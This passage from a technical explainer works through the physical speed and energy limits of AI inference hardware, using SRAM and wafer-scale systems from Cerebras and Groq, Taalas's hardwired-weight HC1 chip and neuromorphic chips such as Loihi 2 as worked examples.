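In the last column, each user receives about 42 tokens a second. DeepSeek V3 has nearly 700 billion weights, but it can be faster than the much smaller Llama 3 70B because it is a mixture-of-experts model.

In the middle row, Llama 3 405B has about 402 GB of weights at 8 bits each. The 128 chips read a combined 512 TB a second, so they need 0.79 milliseconds to read the weights. At 780 tokens a second, each token takes 1.28 milliseconds, and the remaining half a millisecond must be exposed latency. If that latency stays the same, 128 chips with Rubin's bandwidth would generate about 1,540 tokens a second, and 128 chips with 30 times the baseline bandwidth about 1,910. Infinitely fast memory would give about 2,010. SRAM would therefore generate tokens only about a quarter faster than the newest HBM, and holding the model would take about 800 chips with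 as much memory as Groq's.

Davies and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying the bandwidth and the exchange time separately. Doubling or quadrupling HBM3's bandwidth helped a great deal, but further increases helped progressively less. Once memory was ten times faster than HBM3, the exchange time became one of the main limits on speed, and cutting it below 2.5 microseconds brought large gains.

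Roughly 2,000 tokens a second per user looks reachable for large models, but 10,000 does not. At 10,000 tokens a second, each token must take no more than 100 microseconds. Llama 3 70B needs 320 exchanges per token by Erdil's count, which leaves 0.31 microseconds for each exchange, even if reading the weights takes no time. The first version of the study estimated 1,000 to 2,500 tokens a second for current and near-future hardware, and the latest version still concludes that speeds beyond 10,000 need better algorithms as well as better hardware. Smaller models and shorter prompts would also help because both reduce the number of bytes to read, and smaller models often have fewer layers.

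Sankaralingam's talk is more optimistic and describes 5,000 tokens a second as easy with established technology. But in its results, only GPT-OSS-120B, which uses 5 billion weights per token, reaches that speed.

Few operators would run GPUs at these limits, because giving all 128 chips to one DeepSeek V3 user produces 2,400 tokens a second, about 2% of what the same chips produce for many users. Xie and colleagues expect Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin, to reach at most 200 tokens a second per user in theory and about 100 in practice. A customer should compare an SRAM system with that practical speed. The LIMINAL figures are more useful for judging whether a faster GPU service is physically possible.

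### Speeds reached in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced Ultrafast, a service that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras wafers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a speed of up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed, which would therefore be about 54. Only selected customers had access at first. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a Cerebras post, confirms that the weights stay in SRAM and that the layers form a pipeline across wafers.

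Other models on Cerebras hardware run at similar speeds. The company serves Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, at close to 1,000 tokens a second. According to VentureBeat, that system uses about 20 CS-3s, each with one wafer. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model, exceeds 1,000 tokens a second, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*.

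Part of this speed comes from speculative decoding, a software method that Cerebras uses for Kimi K2.6, so the wafers complete fewer than 1,000 forward passes a second. GPUs can use the same method, so a fair comparison includes it for both or for neither.

Cerebras also announced the CS-4 in August. It uses the same silicon as the CS-3, but better cooling and about twice the power per wafer let the company double the clock rate. This also doubled the memory bandwidth, while capacity stayed at 44 GB. That goes against assumption 5, but only for chips that previously ran well below the usual limits of power and cooling. Cerebras advertises 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of Rubin and speeds up to 30 times those of GPUs. The formulas predict this gap, because higher bandwidth shortens only the time spent reading from memory.

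Xie and colleagues expected the CS-3 to reach 2,000 tokens a second on frontier models and the CS-4 nearly 4,000. OpenAI's 750 tokens a second is well below the CS-3 estimate. An operator can give up some speed to serve more users on the same wafers, so 750 may reflect a commercial choice as much as a technical limit.

Groq's hardware has produced the highest speeds, on a much smaller model. Nvidia sells it as the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips with 128 GB of SRAM in total. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measured 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion weights, using prompts of 100,000 tokens. The fastest public service reached 870. Tom's Hardware notes that the Groq system was private and handled one request at a time, while the public services were shared between customers.

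At 3,431 tokens a second, each token takes 291 microseconds. If the weights are spread evenly over the rack, its chips can read all 31 GB in less than 1 microsecond. Almost all of the time must therefore go to other work, such as exchanges between chips, arithmetic and work on the long prompt's cache.

Nvidia's own demonstration reached 10,996 tokens a second on the same model. That is 91 microseconds per token, enough for about 260 sequential hops between chips if the chips did nothing else. The demonstration passes the 10,000 mark, but with a small model, so it is consistent with the LIMINAL study. Results for models with trillions of weights would be a better test of the limits, but Nvidia did not present any.

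### A worked example with three trillion weights

Cerebras published its own worked example in October 2026. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) describes how to run Kimi K3, an open model with about three trillion 4-bit weights, at 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens a second. Each request may contain 256,000 tokens.

Three trillion weights at half a byte each take up 1.5 TB. At 44 GB per wafer, the weights alone need about 34 wafers. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) gives the exact size as 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 32 wafers. Two AI-written summaries of the Cerebras post in SnipVote's *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (2026) put the total at 59 wafers and the time for each handover at 2 microseconds.

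The KV cache probably explains most of the difference. Kimi K3 has 93 layers. In 69 of them, attention keeps a summary of fixed size instead of a growing cache. The other 24, which Chieng calls dense layers, need a full cache for every request. An average layer has about 15 GB of weights, so a 44 GB wafer could hold two of the fixed-size layers, or one dense layer and 29 GB of caches. That layout would take 35 wafers for the fixed-size layers and 24 for the dense ones, 59 in all. The match may be a coincidence, but it fits the company's statement that "the size of on-chip memory sets the ceiling on concurrent requests" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *How Cerebras runs a 3T-parameter model on 44 GB chips*).

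The ratio is similar for Kimi K2.6. Its trillion weights need about 12 wafers, and Cerebras uses about 20. Both systems have roughly 1.7 times as many wafers as the weights alone would fill, so 1.7 is a reasonable first guess for other large models with 4-bit weights.

With 59 wafers, the handovers take 59 × 2 = 118 microseconds per forward pass. At 2,000 tokens a second and one token per pass, a pass takes 500 microseconds, so handovers take up about 24% of that time. At 1,000 tokens a second, the share is 12%. Speculative decoding would also lower the share, because each pass would then take longer than the average time per token.

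Reading takes up far less. A wafer's memory could deliver all 2.8 trillion weights in about 33 microseconds, and a single token uses only some of them. That leaves about 350 microseconds of the 500, or nearly 4 for each layer, for arithmetic, movement of data across the wafer and other delays. Faster SRAM would therefore do little for this model. Faster processing within each layer would do more:

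| Change, starting from 2,000 tokens a second | Time per pass (microseconds) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 2,000 |
| Handovers of 5 microseconds, as on the CS-3 | 677 | about 1,480 |
| Everything on the wafers twice as fast | 309 | about 3,240 |
| Everything on the wafers infinitely fast | 118 | about 8,470 |

The count of 59 handovers may be too low. The model interleaves the two kinds of layer, so if a wafer holds two layers that are not adjacent, a token has to pass through that wafer twice.

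The same arithmetic can be used to check a bolder claim. In *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, the product page for the CS-4, Cerebras promises more than 1,000 tokens a second on models with over 10 trillion weights. At 4 bits, 10 trillion weights fill 114 wafers, and with the 1.7-fold allowance the system would need about 193. At 2 microseconds each, the handovers would take 386 of the 1,000 microseconds available per token, so the links do not rule out the claim. The CS-3's 5-microsecond handovers would have ruled it out, because 193 of them take 965 microseconds and leave only 35 for everything else.

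### Hardware and power for each user

These systems have a high upfront cost because their memory capacity is low. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, needs about 20 wafers to run with a context of a million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. They put the minimum requirement at over $20 million and 1 megawatt of power.

That is at least $78,000 of equipment for each of 256 simultaneous requests. A CS-4 rack with three wafers draws 125 to 135 kilowatts, or about 43 kilowatts per wafer, so 40 wafers draw 1.7 megawatts, nearly 7 kilowatts per request. Long prompts account for much of the cost and power because the extra 20 wafers mostly hold caches. This is why Xie and colleagues expected OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras to 256,000 tokens of context instead of a million.

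The energy used per token also depends on whether the pipeline is full. With one request on the 59-wafer Kimi K3 system, 58 wafers are idle at any moment. If the idle wafers still drew full power, the system would use 2.6 megawatts to produce 2,000 tokens a second, or about 1,300 joules per token. With 59 requests spaced along the pipeline, every wafer stays busy and each user still gets 2,000 tokens a second. The energy would then fall to about 22 joules per token, reducing the electricity needed for a million tokens from about 355 kilowatt-hours to about 6.

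Cerebras also groups several requests into each position in the pipeline, which lowers the energy per token further until the extra arithmetic slows the wafers or the caches no longer fit.

Patel and Singh estimate that fetching data from off-chip memory takes hundreds of times as much energy as reading it from SRAM. But a GPU can spread the energy of one fetch over a large batch, and it has enough memory to hold that batch's caches. Davies and colleagues found that SRAM and wafer designs were almost ten times less cost-effective than the alternatives for slow service. For very fast service on a small model with short prompts, however, the wafer design produced at least ten times as many tokens per watt as the others.

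Users who accept slightly less speed can save a great deal on any of these systems. In the first version of the study, lowering the speed of Llama 3 70B from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second allowed much larger batches, which let HBM chips generate nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. The single-user limit is therefore a poor guide to the speed a provider will offer, and an even worse guide to the price it will charge.

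### Prefill and decode on different chips

Prefill needs arithmetic more than bandwidth, so a wafer processing prompts makes little use of its memory bandwidth, its most expensive feature. Operators can instead process the prompt on GPUs and send the resulting KV cache to the wafers, which then generate the answer.

Cerebras has used this arrangement in its cloud service since November 2026. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes a deployment of GPT-OSS-120B in which AMD GPUs handle prefill and CS-3s handle decode. The deployment produced five times as many tokens per megawatt as CS-3s alone, and each user received tokens as fast as before. If the wafers did the same amount of decoding per watt as before, at least 80% of their capacity must previously have gone to processing prompts. The baseline was Cerebras's own earlier system, so the result does not show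 how the combination compares with GPUs alone.

The transfer adds little time because it happens only once per request. In Erdil's example from the last section, a conversation of 100,000 tokens had a cache of 36 GB. A CS-3 would receive it in about a quarter of a second over its network connection, which carries 150 GB a second. The user waits slightly longer for the first token, and the later ones arrive at full speed.

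Disaggregation also explains some of the disagreement about the CS-4's efficiency. Xie and colleagues calculate that the hardware does at best slightly more work per watt than the CS-3, since power and speed both roughly doubled. Cerebras advertises up to ten times the throughput per watt for the "CS-4 solution", a figure that probably includes the effect of moving prefill to other chips.

Sankaralingam (2026), in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, argues that a roofline calculation makes the difference between prefill and decode obvious, yet chip companies kept selling one design for both. Researchers formally described the split in 2024, and Sankaralingam estimates that mixed hardware could raise throughput by 1.8 to 2.5 times. Nvidia first planned the Rubin CPX, a prefill chip whose cheaper memory delivered only 2 TB a second. After the Groq deal, it dropped that chip in favour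 of one specialised for decode. StorageReview reports that Nvidia describes Groq's chip as a "decode model booster" for its GPUs and claims up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt.

A more direct way around the capacity limit is to divide the work so that GPUs keep the KV caches and compute attention, while the SRAM chips hold only the feed-forward weights. Both Nvidia and Cerebras plan for this. But data must then cross between the two kinds of chip twice in every layer. For a model with 80 layers and crossings of 3 microseconds, that takes 480 microseconds per token and limits a user to about 2,100 tokens a second. If a link to a GPU could match Groq's 350 nanoseconds, the crossings would take only 56 microseconds per token.

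Mixed systems are less flexible than a fleet of identical GPUs. An operator fixes the ratio of prefill chips to decode chips when ordering the hardware, and Xie and colleagues doubt that any one ratio will suit the five or more years such systems stay in use. Reasoning models have already increased decoding by writing longer answers. AI agents have since reduced prefill, because they often resend the same text and the system can reuse its cache.

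## Recalculate it for chips built around one fixed model

An SRAM chip still reads its weights for every token, but its operator can load a different model at any time. Taalas, a company founded in Toronto in 2023, builds each chip for a single model and fixes the weights in the silicon, so the weights don't need to be loaded and the operator can't switch to another model.

### How weights become part of a chip

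A factory makes a chip in layers, and for most layers it shines light through a photomask, a kind of stencil that marks where material should go. The lowest layers form the transistors, and the upper ones form the metal wires that connect them. In mask ROM, a type of read-only memory, the pattern on a mask determines whether each cell holds a 0 or a 1. Intelligibberish's *Taalas HC1* (2026) reports that Taalas's first chip, the HC1, stores its weights in mask ROM.

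Read-only cells save a lot of space. Taalas says the HC1 has 53 billion transistors, and the model on it has 8 billion weights. That is fewer than seven transistors per weight, even counting every transistor on the chip. SRAM uses six transistors per bit, so a 4-bit weight would take 24 for storage alone.

In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences propose putting a model's weights in the chip's wiring. A 4-bit weight can have only 16 values, so their circuit adds up the inputs that share a weight and then multiplies each total once, where an ordinary circuit would multiply every input by its weight. If the inputs are 2, 4 and 6 and the weights are 3, 5 and 3, the circuit calculates 3 × (2 + 6) + 5 × 4. Each neuron in their example, GPT-OSS-120B, takes 2,880 inputs, so it needs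 16 multipliers instead of 2,880. The weights exist only as the routes of the wires, which take each input to the group for its weight.

This takes 93% less area than giving every weight its own constant multiplier. It takes about as much area as the SRAM that would store the same weights, but the SRAM would still need separate arithmetic circuits.

Some memory has to stay writable because the KV cache changes with every token. Operators may also want to adjust the model, and CNX Software (2026) reports that the HC1 supports low-rank adapters (LoRAs) for this. An adapter leaves the weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the output becomes Wx + B(Ax). If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, A and B together have about 131,000, less than 1% as many. An adapter can specialise a model or correct some of its faults, but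 it can't make an old model equivalent to its successor.

For a fixed model, the time to read the weights drops out of the formula:

time per token = layers × (arithmetic time per layer + exchanges per layer × time per exchange) + (cache bytes ÷ cache bandwidth)

Assumption 1, that the processor fetches its weights from separate memory, fails completely here. The cache still obeys the roofline model.

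### The speed of the HC1

The HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Notebookcheck quotes Taalas's figure of 16,960 tokens a second. Taalas measured this itself, for one user, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each.

At that speed, a token takes 59 microseconds, or about 1.8 for each of the model's 32 layers. A conventional chip would need a bandwidth of about 68 TB a second to read 4 GB of 4-bit weights in that time. This is 20 times the bandwidth of an H100 but less than half that of a single Groq LP30. The LP30 holds only half a gigabyte, though, so eight of them would have to share the model and exchange results. The HC1 fits the whole model on one chip, so assumption 2, the microsecond for each exchange between chips, doesn't apply to it either.

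The HC1 stores its weights in a mix of 3 and 6 bits, rather than 4, according to beAroundHere's *Taalas Develops ASIC Chip Running Llama 3.1 at 17,000 Tokens Per Second*. Depending on the mix, the equivalent bandwidth is between 51 and 102 TB a second. Storing weights in fewer bits, called quantisation, usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and a 3-bit weight can have only eight values. *How Taalas HC1 Embeds Llama 3.1 8B in Silicon to Achieve 17k*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, lists "quantization trade-offs" among the chip's drawbacks. How much quality the HC1 loses is unclear, so a buyer should compare its answers with those of the 16-bit model before treating 17,000 tokens a second as the speed of Llama 3.1 8B.

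Precision also affects the comparison with GPUs. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), Taalas claimed 73 times the speed of an Nvidia H200 at a tenth of the power, which implies about 233 tokens a second for the H200. The H200's memory delivers 4.8 TB a second, enough to read the model's 16-bit weights 300 times a second, so the baseline looks like a well-run GPU with 16-bit weights. With 4-bit weights, the same GPU could in principle reach 1,200 tokens a second. That would reduce the HC1's speed advantage from 73-fold to 14-fold, which is still large.

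Taalas says a whole server uses 2.5 kilowatts. Even if the server served only one user, at 16,960 tokens a second, it would use no more than 0.15 joules per token.

The HC1's headline speed applies to short conversations, because long prompts would slow the chip down considerably. With 16-bit numbers, Llama 3.1 8B adds about 131 KB to the cache for every token, so the cache held roughly a quarter of a gigabyte at the end of Taalas's test. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would need 13 GB. SRAM as dense as that in Liu and colleagues' design would need nearly seven times the area of the entire HC1 to hold that much. Memory as fast as that of Nvidia's Rubin GPU could hold it, but reading it would take 0.64 milliseconds per token and limit the user to about 1,560 tokens a second.

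### The Hardwired-Neurons design

Liu and colleagues asked whether the same idea could work for GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times as large. They first estimated the simplest version, which has a multiplier for every weight. It would cover 176,000 square millimetres, far more than fits on one chip, and would need over 200 different sets of masks to manufacture. At about $30 million a set, the masks alone would cost $6 billion.

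Putting the weights into the wiring reduces this to 16 chips. A full set of masks for each would still cost $480 million, so the chips differ only in a few upper wiring layers and share the masks for the rest, including the most expensive ones, which print the finest details. That cuts the mask cost to $65 million. With testing, packaging, design tools and other expenses, the first build comes to $184 million. A later version with new weights would cost $44.3 million, because the factory could reuse the shared masks.

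Nobody has built this system. The researchers laid out the circuits with standard design software for a 5-nanometre process, confirmed that the layout met the manufacturing rules and could run at 1 GHz, and used a simulator to estimate the speed of the 16 chips together.

Their main result is 249,960 tokens a second, 5,555 times the speed they measured on an H100. But this is the combined throughput for 216 requests in progress at once, in a pipeline with six stages for each of the model's 36 layers. Each user would get about 1,160 tokens a second, or perhaps slightly more on an otherwise idle system. In the researchers' own comparison, Cerebras's cloud service reached 2,940 tokens a second on the same model.

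A token spends about 24 microseconds in each layer of this design, compared with 1.8 on the HC1, probably because the chips exchange results at least seven times per layer. Removing the weight reads therefore gives one user little extra speed if the model must still be split so finely between chips.

The H100 figure of 45 tokens a second is also very low. GPT-OSS-120B uses about 5 billion weights per token, or 2.5 GB at 4 bits, which an H100 can read about 1,340 times a second. A GPU serving a large batch would produce far more than 45 tokens a second in total, so the factor of 5,555 is a poor guide to what a buyer would gain.

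The choice of baseline matters even more for the cost estimate. Liu and colleagues compare a rack of eight of their systems, which would cost $186 million over three years, with 10,000 H100s, which would cost $530 million. The rack would produce 2 million tokens a second, and the GPUs would produce 450,000, or 45 each. Sankaralingam's results, which are calculated limits, imply about 890 tokens a second per GPU on DeepSeek V3, a much larger model. At that rate, about 2,250 GPUs could match the rack for around $119 million. The fixed design would then be cheaper only if the operator needed well over 2 million tokens a second from this one model.

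### When fixing a model pays

A fixed chip has to earn back the cost of its masks before a better model replaces the one on it. The operator breaks even when

N × g × (L − D) = F

N is the number of GPUs that the fixed chips replace, and g is the monthly cost of one GPU. L is the number of months from the release of the model's weights until the model is replaced, D is the number of months it takes to turn the weights into working chips, and F is the one-time cost of the new chips.

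Liu and colleagues' estimate for the GPU cluster gives a g of about $1,470. The table uses their costs for GPT-OSS-120B and shows the minimum number of GPUs the chips would have to replace. It excludes electricity and extra copies of the chips, which are cheap compared with the masks.

| Months the model stays in use | New weights only, chips ready after 2 months | New weights only, after 6 months | Entirely new design, after 6 months |
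|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7,500 | never pays | never pays |
| 12 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 20,800 |
| 24 | 1,400 | 1,700 | 6,900 |

Chip delivery delays matter most when an operator replaces its model often. An operator that does so every six months gains nothing from chips that take six months to arrive, however many tokens it sells. The same delay raises the break-even point only modestly for an operator that keeps its model for two years.

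Taalas's own process may be fast enough. SiliconANGLE reports that only two of the HC1's more than 100 layers change between models, and that Taalas needs about two months to reach tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) describes this as a two-month cycle from model to silicon. The real delay is longer if the two months exclude manufacturing and testing.

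The HC1 illustrates the risk of delay, though it is not a fair test because it was the company's first chip. According to *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024), Cerebras was already running Llama 3.1 8B at about 1,800 tokens a second in August 2024. Taalas presented the HC1 a year and a half later, in February 2026. By then the model was old, and anyone who wanted to run it at high speed had been able to do so on a programmable chip since 2024.

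The two cheaper columns also require the next model to have the same shape as the last. Liu and colleagues leave adapters and changes to the size and number of layers for future work. An AI company that changes its models' architecture with each release would pay for an entirely new design every time. The best candidates are therefore models that many people use for a long time without needing the latest abilities, such as those for speech, translation or simple classification.

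AMD evidently thinks there is a market. AMD (2026) announced on 6 August 2026 that it had agreed to buy Taalas, and it completed the purchase on 17 November. 박 (2026) reports in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* that the price was about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions. AMD plans to combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs. It could do this through speculative decoding, with a small fixed model drafting tokens for a large model on the GPUs. At the HC1's speed, drafting four tokens would take about a quarter of a millisecond, and the large model could change without a new chip.

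### Models with hundreds of billions of weights

Chip area sets the size of a fixed system:

| Design | Area per billion weights (square millimetres) |
|---|---|
| HC1 | 102 |
| Liu and colleagues, weights in the wires | 110 |
| Cerebras wafer, 4-bit weights in SRAM | 525 |
| One multiplier per weight | about 1,470 |

All of a model's weights count here, including those in mixture-of-experts sub-networks that a given token does not use. An inactive sub-network takes up only memory on a GPU, but on a fixed chip it needs its own circuits, which draw little power while idle. In Liu and colleagues' design, the hardwired part covers 69% of each chip but uses only 25% of the power.

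Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would fill about 350 chips like the HC1. Taalas is designing a second chip, the HC2, for models of about 20 billion weights, and Kimi K3 would need 140 of them. The first build also costs more for larger models. Liu and colleagues estimate $38 million for Llama 3 8B, $353 million for DeepSeek V3 and $462 million for Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. A linear extrapolation gives roughly $1 billion for Kimi K3.

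For one user, a fixed chip would be only slightly faster than a chip that keeps the weights in SRAM. On the Cerebras system for Kimi K3, reading the weights takes at most 33 of the 500 microseconds per pass, so eliminating the reads would make it at most about 7% faster. If 350 fixed chips formed a pipeline with links as fast as Groq's, the handovers between chips would take about 122 microseconds per pass, slightly longer than the handovers between the Cerebras wafers. The fixed system could still be smaller and use less energy, since it needs about a fifth as much silicon to hold the weights.

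Taalas is much more optimistic about large models. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports that the company simulated DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, at about 12,000 tokens a second for one user, or 83 microseconds per token. At 20 billion weights per chip, the model needs at least 34 chips. If each handover between chips took 2 microseconds, as between Cerebras's newest wafers, handovers would use 68 of the 83 microseconds and leave about 0.25 microseconds for each of the 61 layers. If each handover took 0.35 microseconds, each layer would have about 1.2 microseconds, still less than the 1.8 it takes on the HC1, where the layers are far smaller. The simulated speed therefore requires very fast links and faster layers than Taalas has demonstrated, or help from speculative decoding. If each layer took 24 microseconds, as in Liu and colleagues' design, a user would get fewer than 700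 tokens a second.

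## Work out when a neuromorphic chip saves time or energy

A chip with fixed weights never has to read them from memory, but it still computes with every active weight for every token. Neuromorphic chips are designed to skip part of that computation, and how much they save depends mostly on how many signals the network sends.

### Neurons that send spikes

Most neuromorphic chips run spiking neural networks. Each neuron keeps a running total of its input, called the membrane potential after its biological counterpart. The standard version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. On a digital chip, time advances in steps, and at each step the neuron computes

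V(t) = λ × V(t − 1) + Σ wᵢ × sᵢ(t)

V is the membrane potential, wᵢ is the weight of the connection from input neuron i, and sᵢ(t) is 1 if that neuron has just spiked and 0 if it has not. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old potential that remains after the leak. If V reaches a set threshold, the neuron sends a spike and subtracts the threshold from V. (Some designs reset V to a fixed value instead.)

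For example, a neuron might have a threshold of 1, a λ of 0.9, and two inputs with weights of 0.5 and 0.4. In step 1 the first input spikes, and V becomes 0.5. In step 2 neither input spikes, and V leaks to 0.45. In step 3 V leaks to 0.405, then both inputs spike and add 0.9, which brings V to 1.305. This is above the threshold, so the neuron sends a spike and subtracts 1 from V, leaving 0.305.

Each spike adds a weight to the neuron's total, so the neuron never multiplies an input by a weight. A silent input adds nothing, so the chip can skip reading that input's weights. On digital hardware, skipping these reads saves more than avoiding the multiplications, according to *All in one timestep* (2025).

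A spike is either on or off, so it carries little information. Many networks represent a number by counting spikes over several steps, which engineers call rate coding. Four steps can represent five values, from zero to four spikes. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) shows that T steps carry as much information as a conventional number with log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up. Fifteen steps therefore carry as much information as one 4-bit number.

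Graded spikes avoid this repetition because each one carries an integer. On Loihi 2, Intel's current research chip, the integer can have up to 24 bits, according to *Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2* (2023). The chip then has to go back to multiplying, but a single step may be enough.

### What happens on the chip

A Loihi 2 chip has 120 cores for neurons, each with its own memory. *Efficient Neuromorphic Signal Processing with Loihi 2* (2021) describes the flow of work inside a core:

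1. A spike arrives, and the core looks up the list of weights that belong to it.
2. The core adds those weights to the totals of the receiving neurons, for use in the next time step.
3. Meanwhile, the neurons update their potentials from the totals of the previous step.
4. Neurons that reach their threshold send spikes, and the chip routes them to other cores.

Engineers call this event-driven computation. In SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic computer from the University of Manchester, whole processors sleep until a spike arrives, according to an interview with Oliver Rhodes of the university (Scallan, 2026, *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*).

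Communication is asynchronous, meaning each spike is sent when it is ready, without waiting for a chip-wide clock. But Loihi 2's cores wait for each other at the end of each time step, because a neuron needs all its input for one step before it can start the next. The chip coordinates this with a check called barrier synchronisation.

### From Mead's circuits to Loihi 2

The physicist and engineer Carver Mead proposed neuromorphic circuits in the 1980s. According to *The neurobench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2025), the word then referred only to circuits that use the physical properties of silicon to reproduce the physics of neurons. In such an analogue circuit, the charge on a capacitor can serve as a neuron's membrane potential, and the charge leaks away without the circuit having to calculate the leak.

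The retrospective *Neuromorphic Engineering* (Mead, 2022) says that digital computers waste energy mainly by charging the wires that carry data. This takes most of their energy and makes an operation use over 1,000 times as much as it needs to. Sending a signal off the chip takes at least another 1,000 times as much energy and 100 times as long. Mead adds that digital chips that keep data local have already cut the power for a given operation by factors of 10 to 1,000. Much of the benefit is therefore available without analogue circuits or spikes.

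Later designers mostly built digital chips. IBM's TrueNorth (2014) ran a million neurons on about 65 milliwatts. SpiNNaker simulates neurons in software on a million small processors, typically in steps of one millisecond to match the pace of biology. Its successor, SpiNNaker2, is a commercial product made by Sparxity, which has installed 656,640 cores at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, as Peddie (2026) reports in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*. At 152 cores per chip, the figure given in *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation* (2023), that is 4,320 chips.

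Intel's first Loihi (2018) had fixed neuron types and on-or-off spikes. Loihi 2 added programmable neurons and graded spikes, and it is up to ten times as fast, according to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024).

BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, still uses analogue neurons, which run about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons, not 1,000 times faster than a computer. Biological neurons respond over milliseconds, so these circuits respond over microseconds, while a GPU's clock cycle takes less than a nanosecond.

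### How time, space and energy scale

Conventional computers have a von Neumann architecture, in which a processor fetches instructions and data from a separate memory. Aimone's 2025 theory compares this with an ideal neuromorphic machine that has separate hardware for every neuron and connection. The theory describes an algorithm by its total number of operations and its depth, which is the number of operations in the longest chain where each needs the result of the one before. For example, ((5 − 2) × (3 − 1))³ has four operations but a depth of three, because the two subtractions can happen at the same time.

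| Machine | Time grows with | Space grows with | Energy grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, p processors | total operations ÷ p, but never less than the depth | p, plus memory | total operations |
| Ideal neuromorphic | depth | total operations | changes of state |
| Real neuromorphic | up to depth × neurons per core | total operations ÷ neurons per core | changes of state |

The ideal machine runs in the shortest possible time because nothing waits for a free processor. But a conventional computer with enough processors would be just as fast, so Aimone finds no speed advantage that holds for every algorithm. Real chips are slower than the ideal because each core processes its neurons one at a time.

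The main weakness of neuromorphic chips is how few connections each one can hold. The largest Loihi 2 system, Hala Point, has 1,152 chips with up to 128 billion connections, or about 111 million per chip, according to *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025). At that rate, Llama 3 70B would need about 630 chips, and Kimi K3 about 25,000. An algorithm needs less space if it reuses neurons through feedback connections, but a model whose layers all have different weights can't do this within a forward pass.

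The possible advantage is in energy. A conventional processor uses energy for every operation, even if the result is the same as before. In an ideal neuromorphic machine, a part whose state doesn't change uses none. Aimone divides the energy used in one time step among four tasks: updating the potentials, generating spikes, adding weights at the receiving neurons, and carrying spikes across the machine. The energy for the last three rises and falls with the number of spikes. Carrying spikes is likely to use the most energy in a large system, because they have farther to travel.

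This favours algorithms whose activity falls as they run. Suppose a simulation divides a metal plate into a million points and repeatedly updates each point's temperature from its neighbours. As the plate approaches a steady temperature, fewer points change, so fewer neurons spike and each step uses less energy. A standard program on a conventional computer would keep updating all million points. Aimone also expects gains for random sampling, searches through large graphs, and simulations of many independent agents.

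Neuromorphic chips help less with dense neural networks. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer and a fixed share of them spike, the energy grows with the product of the two layers' sizes, just as on a GPU. Aimone suggests that networks with a fixed number of inputs per neuron could avoid this growth, but we don't yet know whether they can perform as well as conventional networks. For today's language models, any saving can only be by a constant factor.

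### The energy break-even

Suppose a layer has C connections. A conventional chip performs one multiplication, with its addition, for each of them and uses C × E(multiply). A spiking chip runs the layer for T time steps, and in each step a fraction a of the connections carries a spike. Each of these events costs E(event), which covers routing the spike, reading the weight and adding it to the potential. The layer therefore uses T × a × C × E(event). C cancels out, and the spiking chip saves energy only when

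T × a × E(event) < E(multiply)

For example, if an event uses 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a multiplication uses 0.5, a neuromorphic chip running for one time step saves energy only if fewer than 5% of its connections are active. With four steps, the limit is an average of 1.25% per step.

Both energy figures are roughly realistic. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) gives about 15 picojoules per event for the first Loihi, which would lower the limits to 3.3% and 0.8%. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and performs at most about 1,000 trillion 8-bit multiplications a second, each with its addition, so each multiplication uses 0.7 picojoules, including the addition, memory and control. A poorly used GPU is much easier to beat. At 40% utilisation and the same power, a multiplication would use about 1.8 picojoules, and the limits with a 10-picojoule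 event would rise to about 18% and 4.4%.

The chip updates each neuron's potential even when the neuron doesn't spike, and the formula leaves out the time and energy this takes. The omission hardly matters in a large layer, because each neuron has thousands of connections and the update adds little time or energy per connection.

Yan and colleagues built a more detailed model and made a stricter comparison. They paired each spiking network with a conventional one that had the same layers and weights and used just enough bits per number to carry the same information. Both networks ran on the same kind of chip, with weights in local memory. With five time steps, the spiking network used less energy only if fewer than 5.7% of its neurons spiked per step.

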